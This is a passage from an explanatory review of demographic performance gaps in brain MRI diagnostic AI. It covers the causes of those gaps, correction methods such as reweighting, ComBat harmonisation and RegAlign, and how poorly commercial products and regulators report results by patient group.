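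Errors in one group's diagnoses can also harm other groups. Suppose 80% of people with certain signs on their scans are ill, but doctors miss a quarter of the cases in group B, so only 60% of the people with these signs in that group are diagnosed. A model that can recognise group B will learn a risk of 80% for group A and 60% for group B, while one that cannot will learn 70% for both if the groups are the same size. At a threshold of 65%, the first model would miss all the ill patients with these signs in group B, and the second would miss none.

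In *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, Jones and Glocker (2025) tested this idea on chest X-rays, skin photographs and eye images. They relabelled a quarter of the diseased people in one group as healthy, then trained disease classifiers on the altered data. Accuracy did not fall significantly in datasets where a second classifier predicted the group with an AUROC below 0.9. Where the group was easier to predict, accuracy fell more for the mislabelled group, and the other group was largely unaffected. The study did not include brain MRI, but Avci and colleagues' networks predicted sex from brain scans with a balanced accuracy above 0.9. If doctors underdiagnosed one sex, a brain MRI classifier trained on their diagnoses would therefore probably underdiagnose it too.

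### Changing the share of women in ADNI

In *Feature robustness and sex differences in medical imaging*, Petersen, Feragen and colleagues (2022) tested whether a shortage of one sex in the training data causes a gap in Alzheimer's detection. They used ADNI scans of 335 people with the disease and 648 healthy people. Each of their five test sets had 25 people from each combination of sex and diagnosis. For training and validation, they varied the share of women (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%) but always used 379 people, 34% of whom had the disease.

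The researchers compared two types of model. One was a logistic regression that used only age, head size and the volumes of the hippocampus and the nearby entorhinal cortex. The other was a neural network that used the whole scan. They also tested both on 514 people with mild cognitive impairment, to see whether the models could identify the 254 who developed Alzheimer's disease within five years.

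Both models generally did better for women, and the logistic regression was more accurate overall than the network. The share of women in the training data had no significant effect on the logistic regression or on the network's detection of Alzheimer's disease. In people with mild impairment, however, having more women in the training data improved the network's accuracy for both sexes. It also significantly improved AUROC, but only in men.

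A shortage of training cases cannot explain this pattern, because the model should then do worse on men as women replace them in the training data. Dsouza and colleagues' classifiers trained on only one sex did about equally well on either sex, which also suggests that a shortage of one sex matters little for this task. Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023) suggest one possible reason, which is that brain scans of women and men look fairly similar after software aligns them to a common template. They note that chest X-rays differ more between the sexes.

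It is less clear why women's scans were more useful for training. The 2022 study suggests that the disease progresses faster in women once doctors suspect it, which could make its signs clearer. It also suggests that women have worse symptoms than men with the same brain damage, and so are diagnosed earlier. But an earlier diagnosis should mean less shrinkage, which would make the disease harder to detect in women. Neufang and colleagues suggested instead that women are diagnosed later. The 2022 researchers could have tested this with the hippocampal volumes they had already measured.

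Age is another possible explanation. Among people who had Alzheimer's disease or later developed it, the women were 72 on average and the men almost 76. Replacing men with women therefore probably also made the patients in the training set younger, and shrinkage may be easier to distinguish from normal ageing in younger patients.

As in Klingenberg and colleagues' study, the published p-values overstate the certainty because they treat repeated tests on the same people as independent. The p-value for the logistic regression's advantage in women with mild impairment is below 10⁻²⁰, but it comes from testing 125 versions of the model on only 210 women and 304 men. With an AUROC of around 0.75, the gap would have to be about 0.09 for a 95% interval that accounts for which people were sampled to exclude zero.

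In a similar experiment with age, training on more young people tended to improve performance in young people and worsen it in older ones. Most of these trends were not significant, but a shortage of training data from an age group would produce this pattern. The age mix of the training data may therefore matter more than the sex mix.

### Linking sex or race to the diagnosis

Achara and colleagues tested a different cause, a shortcut tied to the group. They had predicted sex and race from scans in three datasets, but ran this experiment only in ADNI. They skewed the training sets so that most people with Alzheimer's disease were from one group and most healthy people were from the other, then reversed this link in the test sets. For comparison, they also trained networks on sets with the usual proportions of each sex and race. They used two types of network, a ResNet50 pretrained on other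 data and a Swin transformer trained from scratch.

Performance dropped significantly after training on the sets skewed by sex. The networks generally did better on the combinations of sex and diagnosis that were common in training and worse on the rare ones, and the drop was steeper for people with Alzheimer's disease than for healthy people. The drop was smaller after training on the sets skewed by race, probably because ADNI has too few Black participants to create as strong a link between race and diagnosis.

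Two other explanations are possible. The network might fail on women with the disease because it saw few of them in training, rather than because it uses being female as a sign of health. The skewed and ordinary networks also had different test sets. If a network is less accurate for men with the disease, for example, its overall score will fall when the test set includes more of them.

To look for more direct evidence of a shortcut, the researchers used Grad-CAM, which estimates how much each area of an image contributes to a network's output. They ranked brain regions by their contribution in three networks: one trained on ordinary data, one trained on skewed data, and one trained to predict sex or race. They subtracted each region's rank in the ordinary network from its rank in each of the other two. If the skewed network had begun to rely on patients' sex, the same regions should have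 gained importance in both comparisons. The table gives the correlations between the two sets of differences.

| Skewed training set | ResNet50 | Swin transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, first set | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Sex, second set | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Race | 0.32 | 0.08 |

These correlations should be compared with 0.5 rather than zero, because both sets of differences subtract the same ranks and would be expected to correlate at 0.5 even if the three networks' rankings were unrelated. Achara and colleagues ran a second test to allow for this. The results were significant in both networks for the first sex-skewed set and in neither for the second. The transformer's result for race was also significant, which is puzzling with a correlation of only 0.08, unless it was significant for being unusually low.

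The first sex-skewed set is therefore fairly good evidence that a network can use sex as a shortcut when the link is strong. This was hard to see in the maps, and the researchers struggled at first to find common patterns in them.

### Changing the training mix for segmentation

In *A Study of Demographic Bias in CNN-based Brain MR Segmentation*, Ioannou, Chockler and colleagues (2022) found the pattern expected from a shortage of training data for a group. They trained a network to outline 78 brain regions using scans from 140 white people in ADNI, varying the share of women from 0% to 100%. They tested it on 185 white women and 185 white men and controlled for age, diagnosis, scanner maker and field strength.

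| Comparison of Dice overlap | Regions significantly worse | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|
| White women: training on men only instead of women only | 53 of 78 | 0.040 |
| White men: training on women only instead of men only | 36 of 78 | 0.041 |
| Training on equal numbers: white women compared with white men | 3 of 78 | 0.048 |

No region differed significantly in the opposite direction. The researchers did not correct for the number of tests, but with 78 regions and a significance level of 0.01, chance would produce only about one false alarm per comparison. The first two rows are strong evidence that the training mix caused the changes, because each row compares results on the same test participants, scans and reference outlines. However, the effects were small. Most differences in overlap across the whole brain were not significant, even though training on a single sex is far more extreme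 than the imbalance in most datasets.

In most regions, every network did better on men, even the one trained only on women, so a shortage of women in the training data cannot explain the gap. Ioannou and colleagues suggest that the algorithm is responsible, but the reference outlines could also be responsible. They came from an automatic program, MALPEM, rather than a human expert, and the program may have been less consistent in women.

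The networks did worse for Black women than for white women, by up to 0.078 in one region after training on white women and up to 0.087 in another after training on white men. These gaps are about twice the largest effects of changing the sex mix in the training data. But each group had only 36 people. ADNI also had too few Black participants with reference outlines for the researchers to vary their share of the training data, so the gap could come from the lack of Black people in that data or from worse reference outlines for them.

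Danaee and colleagues avoided both problems by using hand-drawn outlines and training on Black participants, though they studied only one small structure. Training and testing on the same race helped some methods but not nnU-Net. They retrained UNesT, one of the methods that had improved, on exactly 30 people from each group. Matching race still raised overlap by 0.014 on the left side, so unequal training sets had not caused the effect. On the right side, the increase was 0.007 and not significant.

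Danaee and colleagues suspect that nnU-Net was unaffected because of the variety in its augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as rotation or added noise). UNesT uses different augmentation, but the two methods also differ in design and length of training, so the cause is not clear. Retraining UNesT with nnU-Net's augmentation would test this explanation.

### Planting a known bias

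In real scans, researchers can never be sure that they have found every cause of a gap. Stanley, Souza and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence* by using SimBA, a program that creates synthetic brain scans. SimBA starts with one average brain and deforms it in ways learned from 50 real scans. It deforms the whole brain to make each synthetic person different, and deforms the left insula to represent a disease.

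The researchers made 2,002 of these scans, about half with the disease. They added a second local deformation to 70% of the diseased brains and 30% of the healthy ones, to act as a shortcut. They made three versions of every synthetic person: one without this second deformation, one with it near the diseased area, and one with it on the other side of the brain. They trained the same network on each version, with the same starting weights and data split, so any change in the gap between versions must come from the second deformation.

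The feature created large gaps between the two groups. When it was near the diseased area, sensitivity was 94% in people assigned to have it and 74% in the others, and the false-positive rates were 27% and 8%. Yet accuracy was almost the same in both groups, at 88% and 87%, and overall accuracy on the held-out test set was 3 points higher than without the feature. Developers who checked only accuracy would have thought the model had improved.

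The study then tested three remedies. Reweighing gives more weight in training to rare combinations of group and diagnosis. A person with the disease but without the feature gets a weight of 0.25/0.15, or 1.67, because such people make up 15% of the data but would make up 25% if the feature and the disease were unrelated. Unlearning trains the network until it can no longer predict who has the feature. The third remedy trains a separate model for each group. The table gives the gap in sensitivity followed by the gap in false-positive rate, in percentage points.

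| Training method | No planted feature | Feature near the disease | Feature far away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −1; −1 | 20; 19 | 16; 11 |
| Reweighing | −1; −1 | 0; −2 | −2; −2 |
| Unlearning | −1; −2 | 11; 14 | 4; 2 |
| Separate models | 23; 19 | 21; 17 | 20; 17 |

Reweighing removed almost all of the gap, but unlearning left more than half of it when the planted feature was near the disease. This happened even though the network could no longer predict the feature better than chance. Stanley and colleagues suggest that the feature and the signs of disease were too similar to separate fully.

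Separate models also had a large gap in the version without a planted feature, so the feature could not have caused it. The gap arose because 70% of one model's training cases had the disease, compared with 30% of the other's. The researchers report that separate models reduced the gap to near zero, but they measured it relative to separate models trained without the feature. The actual gap was about as large as with ordinary training.

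Known ground truth also lets researchers check explanation maps. The ordinary network's maps highlighted both the diseased area and the planted feature. The feature became less prominent after reweighing but remained more visible after unlearning, consistent with the remaining gaps. This supports using such maps to look for shortcuts, though a single local deformation should be easier to find than the many small anatomical differences between women and men.

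SimBA leaves out much of what makes real gaps hard to explain. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) notes that SimBA's biases are limited to local changes in shape or simulated artefacts, while real data contain many interacting biases. In this experiment, every diagnosis was correct, and both groups had the same image quality and disease appearance. The only problem was a misleading link between group and diagnosis, the kind of problem reweighing can fix. The result does not show that reweighing would help if doctors had misdiagnosed one group or if the disease looked different in that group.

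### How strong are the links in ordinary data?

The SimBA and Achara experiments show what a network can do when a group is strongly linked to a diagnosis, but the link between sex and diagnosis in ordinary ADNI data is much weaker. In the 2022 study by Petersen, Feragen and colleagues, men made up 54% of people with Alzheimer's disease and 44% of healthy people. The table gives the balanced accuracy of a model that diagnosed people using only one attribute.

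| Attribute | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| SimBA's planted feature | 70% |
| Field strength in ADNI | 59% |
| Sex in ADNI | 55% |

A network would gain little from using sex as a shortcut in this sample, so this is unlikely to explain a large gap. Scanner field strength would be a more useful shortcut, because 52% of the people with Alzheimer's disease had a 1.5 tesla scan, compared with 34% of the healthy people. An auditor should therefore check whether women and men had different scanners before attributing a gap to sex.

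The gap that Klingenberg and colleagues found is harder to explain by a shortage of scans from one sex, or by the model using sex as a shortcut to the diagnosis, because they had balanced the sexes within each diagnosis and age band. The remaining possible causes are differences in disease course, diagnosis or image quality, and none of the experiments on real scans changed any of these. Researchers could test the first two by comparing women and men who have similar hippocampal shrinkage and whose diagnoses have been confirmed by a test for Alzheimer's proteins. If the gap disappeared, they would need to make each change separately to find out whether matching for shrinkage or using better diagnoses had removed it.

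## Reducing a gap and reporting what remains

Most methods for reducing a subgroup gap work for only some of its possible causes. They may change the training data, the measurements that software takes from each scan, the training procedure or the decision threshold. Any of them can make the model worse for some patients.

### Collecting and reweighting cases

If the model had too few cases from a group to learn from, the obvious response is to collect more. But this can create a new shortcut if, for example, the new patients all come from one hospital and all have dementia.

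Reweighting makes errors on a small group count for more in training. It needs no new scans, but it makes the model depend heavily on a few people. Suppose a training set has 900 people from one group and 100 from another, and the developer gives each person in the smaller group a weight of 9 so that both groups count equally. A standard formula for the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted people who would give estimates as precise, divides the squared sum of the weights by the sum of the squared weights:

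(900 × 1 + 100 × 9)² / (900 × 1² + 100 × 9²) = 360

Reweighting worked well on SimBA's synthetic scans, where every diagnosis was correct. But in this example, it would make any wrong diagnoses among the 100 people count nine times as much as before.

### Matching distributions and removing correlations

Kernel mean matching gives each person in the training data (the source group) a separate weight, so that the group's weighted average features match those of the group the model should serve better (the target group). People whose scans resemble those of the target group get more weight. For example, if 20% of the source group and 50% of the target group have small hippocampi, people in the source group with small hippocampi get a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and the others get 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. In practice, the method matches many combinations of features at once.

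The method needs no diagnoses from the target group, but it assumes that people with the same measurements have the same risk of disease in both groups. If people in the target group develop dementia with less brain shrinkage, the model can't learn that pattern from the other group's scans, however they are weighted.

A correlation remover instead changes the measurements. It predicts each one from group membership and subtracts the predicted difference, so that every group has the same average. This can remove signs of disease. Suppose the hippocampi average 7 ml in healthy people and 6 ml in patients in both groups, but 20% of group A and 50% of group B are ill. The group averages are then 6.8 and 6.5 ml. The correlation remover removes this 0.3 ml difference, although it comes entirely from disease. This makes everyone in group B appear to have more tissue, relative to group A, than they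 do, so a model that uses one threshold for both groups will miss more of the disease in group B.

### Harmonising measurements with ComBat

ComBat, the most common harmonisation method in this field, treats each brain measurement as a sum:

measurement = average + effects of age, sex and diagnosis + site's shift + site's spread × individual variation

One way to reduce a gap between sites is to estimate how their measurements differ in average and spread, then remove those differences. Suppose similar healthy people have an average hippocampal volume of 7.0 ml at site A, with a standard deviation of 0.5 ml, and 6.6 ml at site B, with a standard deviation of 0.8 ml. Someone at site B with a volume of 5.8 ml is one standard deviation below average, which corresponds to 6.5 ml at site A.

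This works only if ComBat can separate the scanner's effect from the patients'. *ComBAT Harmonization for diffusion MRI* (2025), a guide for scans that track the movement of water in tissue, reports worse results when the ages of the people used to fit the method span only 10 or 20 years. It recommends that participants be as similar as possible across sites in age, sex and health. A hospital that serves mostly one ethnic group may not meet that condition, and harmonisation could then remove real differences between patients.

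Including patients when fitting the harmonization method can also distort its estimates. *Effect of data harmonization of multicentric dataset in ASD/TD classification*, a paper on autism, describes the usual precaution of fitting the method only on healthy participants and then applying it to everyone. Otherwise, harmonization may shrink the difference between patients and controls.

Harmonisation can leak information too. *Efficacy of MRI data harmonization in the age of machine learning* used simulated data and scans of 1,740 healthy people from 36 sites, and found that harmonising before splitting the data made models look more accurate than they were. In the simulations, the effect was worse when sites were small. Fitting ComBat on the training set alone prevents this, but ComBat needs each person's diagnosis to preserve the effect of a disease, and a hospital does not have that for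 a new patient. Hillman, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Imputation-Based Harmonization Mitigates Site Effects Without Data Leakage in Machine Learning Studies*, found that existing ways of combining harmonisation with machine learning leaked data, left some of the site effect in place or weakened real biological signals. Their alternative fills in the unknown outcome with several estimated values.

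ComBat also suits lists of measurements better than whole images. When *Effects of MRI scanner manufacturers in classification tasks with deep learning models* applied a version of it to three-dimensional scans, the resulting images were blurred and had abnormal shifts in brightness. Removing site information inside a network is no safer, since it badly damaged the outlines in Rahbar's segmentation experiment.

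### Setting a threshold for each group

Separate thresholds solved the problem in the earlier example, where groups A and B had equal AUROCs. If a model ranks people less well in one group, equal sensitivity leaves that group with a higher false-positive rate. Suppose a model detects 90% of cases in group A and 75% in group B, with a false-positive rate of 10% in both. Lowering group B's threshold might raise its sensitivity to 90% but its false-positive rate to 30%. Among 1,000 people in group B, including 100 who are ill, the model would detect 15 more cases and wrongly flag 180 more healthy people.

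The hospital must also know each patient's group, and the developer needs enough patients from each group to set its threshold.

A related method, reject option classification, changes only decisions close to the threshold, in favour of the disadvantaged group. Vlontzou, Athanasiou and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative assessment of fairness definitions and bias mitigation strategies*, tested it and other corrections on brain measurements from several cohorts. When the task was to distinguish mild cognitive impairment from Alzheimer's disease, reject option classification improved equalised odds by 46% for race and 57% for gender. Adversarial debiasing worked best for age, with a 40% improvement. However, the study found no significant gender bias before correction, so the 57% improvement may partly reflect the removal of a chance difference.

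### How a gap can close without helping anyone

The next table shows two invented corrections, tested on 100 people with a disease from each of two groups.

| Model | Sensitivity, group A | Sensitivity, group B | Gap | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 75% | 15 points | 35 |
| First correction | 76% | 75% | 1 point | 49 |
| Second correction | 92% | 84% | 8 points | 24 |

The first correction nearly closes the gap by missing 14 more people in group A, without helping anyone in group B. Philosophers call this levelling down. The second correction leaves a larger gap but is better for both groups.

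In *MEDFAIR*, Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022) cite earlier work in which large image models usually reached equality by performing worse for the better-served group, and corrections often made results worse for both groups. They recommend judging diagnostic models by the score for the worst-served group. They think the size of the gap matters more when patients compete for something scarce, such as intensive care beds.

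"MEDFAIR: Benchmarking Fairness for Medical Imaging" compared ten corrections for gaps between patient groups with ordinary training, using ten medical imaging datasets and more than 7,000 trained models. No correction was significantly better than ordinary training on the worst group's AUROC, the AUROC gap or overall AUROC. However, the test could have missed modest benefits. By a rough calculation, a correction had to rank an average of more than three places above ordinary training, among the 11 methods, to count as significantly better. The evidence on brain MRI is also thin, because the two brain datasets, both from ADNI, had only 550 and 110 scans.

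Developers usually train several versions of a model and keep the one with the best overall score. Zong and colleagues instead kept the version with the best score for its worst-scoring group, which took little extra work. This significantly raised that group's AUROC without significantly lowering overall AUROC. Among the training methods, SWAD ranked highest for the worst group. It averages a network's weights from many points in training and uses no information about groups. It tended to improve results for every group but sometimes widened the gap between them.

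### Dementia in three racial and ethnic groups

*Advancing fair and explainable machine learning for neuroimaging dementia pattern classification* (Ho, Charisis and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of corrections in brain MRI. The researchers used scans of 9,007 people from NACC, its newer imaging project SCAN, ADNI and a research centre in South Texas. They compared non-Hispanic White, non-Hispanic African American and Hispanic White people, and left 447 others out of the comparisons because their groups were too small.

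The researchers built a balanced set from NACC and SCAN with the same number of people from each group, matched by age and sex. They used the rest of the data for external testing.

| Group | All: healthy; with dementia | Balanced set | External test |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 4,347; 2,237 | 142; 142 | 4,205; 2,095 |
| African American | 1,070; 193 | 142; 142 | 928; 51 |
| Hispanic | 496; 217 | 142; 142 | 354; 75 |

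The models were XGBoost classifiers, which combine many small decision trees, trained on the volumes of 144 brain regions. The researchers first harmonised the volumes with a version of ComBat that allows for curved age trends. They describe this as aligning healthy people across racial and ethnic groups, so it may have removed some real anatomical differences as well as site effects. They then trained and tested each model 100 times, with 170 people in each test set.

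They compared ordinary training with four corrections: a correlation remover, kernel mean matching, a method that learns from target-group scans without diagnoses, and their own method, RegAlign. RegAlign changes the quantity that training tries to minimise:

total = source error + τ × target error + λ × alignment penalty

The target error is calculated from a small number of diagnosed people in the target group, and it counts missed dementia more heavily than a false alarm. The alignment penalty grows when the model's average risk for patients differs between the two groups, or when its average risk for healthy people does. For example, average risks of 0.8 and 0.6 for patients add (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04. The settings τ and λ control how much each part counts. Lowering the source group's risks would reduce the penalty just as effectively as raising the target group's, so levelling down is possible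 in principle.

The table gives average results after training on all three groups. Some figures are published, and the rest are calculated from the published averages and gaps.

| Result | White | African American | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cases, ordinary training | 11.5% | 30.0% | 25.9% |
| Missed cases, RegAlign | 10.3% | 14.7% | 11.1% |
| False-positive rate, ordinary training | 18.7% | 14.1% | 18.8% |
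| False-positive rate, RegAlign | 19.7% | 12.5% | 13.3% |
| Balanced accuracy, ordinary training | 84.9% | 77.9% | 77.7% |
| Balanced accuracy, RegAlign | 85.0% | 86.4% | 87.8% |

With ordinary training, the model missed more than twice as many African American and Hispanic patients as White patients. The published p-values treat the 100 overlapping runs as independent, but the gaps are too large to dismiss. With 142 patients in each group, rough 95% intervals for the difference from White patients in the share of cases missed are 9 to 28 percentage points for African American patients and 5 to 23 for Hispanic patients.

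A shortage of training cases cannot fully explain these gaps, because each group supplied the same number. Models trained on a single group were most accurate for that group, with balanced accuracies of 81–84%, but White patients had the lowest rate of missed cases whichever group supplied the training data.

Ho and colleagues suggest that the disease may affect the brain differently in each group. The gap may also reflect how patients were diagnosed. In NACC and SCAN, patients' average MMSE scores were 21.0 for White, 18.2 for African American and 18.3 for Hispanic people. Lower scores indicate more severe dementia, which should be easier to detect, yet the model missed more cases in the latter two groups. Hispanic patients also had four years less education on average than White patients, and people with less schooling tend to score lower on such tests regardless of brain health. Some may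 therefore have had less brain disease than their scores suggested.

RegAlign raised balanced accuracy by 8 to 10 points for the other groups without lowering it for White people, for whom it stayed at about 85%. Balanced accuracy is now 2.8 points higher for Hispanic people than for White people, and a 6-point gap has opened in false-positive rates, with more false alarms among healthy White people. The remaining gap in missed cases between African American and White patients is 4.4 points, but its rough interval runs from −3 to 12, so the true gap could be substantial.

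The improvement was less clear after training on White people only. RegAlign reduced missed cases from 34% to 20% in African American patients and from 36% to 18% in Hispanic patients. But the published averages imply that false-positive rates rose by about 7 percentage points in both groups and 4 in White people. Part of the gain therefore came from classifying more people as ill, which a lower threshold would also do. RegAlign also used data from diagnosed people in the target groups, which the ordinary model did not have. Adding these data to the ordinary model's training would show how much the method itself contributes.

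The comparison with the correlation remover is not a fair test of that method. The researchers set its strength to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it removed only 5% of the difference between groups.

On the external data, RegAlign again had the best balance of high accuracy and small gaps, for both missed cases and false positives. Training on all groups gave the best balance for missed cases, while training on White people alone gave the best balance for false positives. The article gives the error rates only in a supplement.

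This is encouraging, since fairness often failed to transfer between hospitals in Yang and colleagues' chest X-ray study. But almost three-quarters of the external participants came from NACC and SCAN, like the training data. With 51 African American patients, a sensitivity of 85% would have a confidence interval of about 10 percentage points either side.

*Addressing AI Bias in MRI‐Based Dementia Classification Among Hispanic Individuals* (Ho, Charisis and colleagues, 2026), a shorter report from the same group, includes results for two of the older corrections without harmonisation. The data came from 2,541 non-Hispanic White and 249 Hispanic people in NACC. When models were trained on White participants, kernel mean matching had the smallest gaps of the methods tested, but balanced accuracy still differed by 6 points between the two groups and the rate of missed cases by 11.2. When models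 were trained on both groups, the correlation remover reduced the gap in balanced accuracy to 4 points and raised overall accuracy by 0.8 points. Dementia was more common among the Hispanic participants (46% vs. 36%), so the correlation remover may also have removed some signs of disease.

### What a hospital can find out about a product

A hospital usually can't retrain a product it buys, so it depends on published tests. For *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026) searched the literature in November 2024 and reviewed 545 studies of 252 radiology products. Only 77 studies (14%) reported results by sex, age, or race and ethnicity along with the number of patients in each group, and only eight did so for race or ethnicity.

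Studies of brain products and MRI products were less likely than average to report any results by group. Ten of 117 brain studies (9%) and seven of 90 MRI studies (8%) did so. The brain studies include CT products, so neither figure describes brain MRI alone. Neither newer studies nor studies funded by manufacturers were significantly more likely to report results by group.

When a study gives only an overall result, a formula from Walston and colleagues shows the lowest sensitivity a group could have:

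lowest possible sensitivity = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) / group's share of patients

The group's share should be its share of patients with the disease. If a dementia product detects 90% of cases and a fifth of patients with dementia are over 85, its sensitivity in that age group could be as low as 50% (1 − 0.10/0.20). For a group that makes up a tenth of patients with dementia, it could be zero.

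Many studies could not have measured a gap well even if they had reported one. The review used tuberculosis products for chest X-rays as an example because those studies often gave the figures needed for the calculation. It estimated that 14 of 21 datasets (67%) risked being too small for a comparison by sex. One study aiming at 90% sensitivity needed at least 139 infected patients of each sex but had 139 in total. Even 139 of each sex would be too few to detect a gap between 90% and 85%, which would take about 680 of each sex by the sample-size formula given earlier.

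Regulators' documents add little information about patients. *Health Disparities and Reporting Gaps in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Enabled Medical Devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the FDA's public summaries for 692 devices authorised between 1995 and 2023. Only 25 (3.6%) reported the race or ethnicity of the people tested or the intended users, and 134 (19.4%) reported age. Ninety-four of the devices were for the nervous system, but the review did not separate those that use brain MRI.

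Reporting has since improved somewhat. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 15.5% of summaries for the 168 devices authorised in 2024 reported race or ethnicity. However, a summary can report who took part without giving results for each group. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found no assessment of bias for 91.3% of devices.

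Differences between scanners get slightly more attention in Japan. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found no approved product with results broken down by age, sex or ethnicity, but three (15%) with results by scanner maker. One program for finding lung nodules had a sensitivity of 65% on GE machines and 69% on Canon machines.

### What the rules ask for

Under TRIPOD+AI, a checklist published in April 2024 for studies of prediction models, researchers should report performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups, and describe any steps they took to make the model fairer. It is a reporting guideline, so it does not bind manufacturers. Bissoto and colleagues note that two other guidelines, FUTURE-AI and PROBAST+AI, call for systematic checks for bias.

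Draft US FDA guidance from January 2025 recommends testing AI devices in subgroups defined by characteristics such as sex, age, race and ethnicity, but FDA guidance is not legally binding. The EU AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias and, where appropriate, to state how well a system performs for specific groups, but not before December 2027. Walston and colleagues point out that neither FDA authorisation nor the CE mark currently shows that a product works equally well for every group.

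An adequate subgroup report for a brain MRI model should include:

- the groups compared, with the number of people with and without the disease in each, and the number whose group is unknown
- the source of the test scans, the scanners and protocols, and a check that nobody in the test set was also in the training data
- how doctors made the diagnoses, and whether this differed between groups
- sensitivity and false-positive rate in each group at the threshold the product uses, plus AUROC and calibration
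- a 95% interval for each gap, calculated by resampling people rather than scans, and the smallest gap the test could have detected
- the share of scans in each group that the product rejected or failed to process
- each group's results before and after any correction, so that readers can see whether a gap closed because one group did worse
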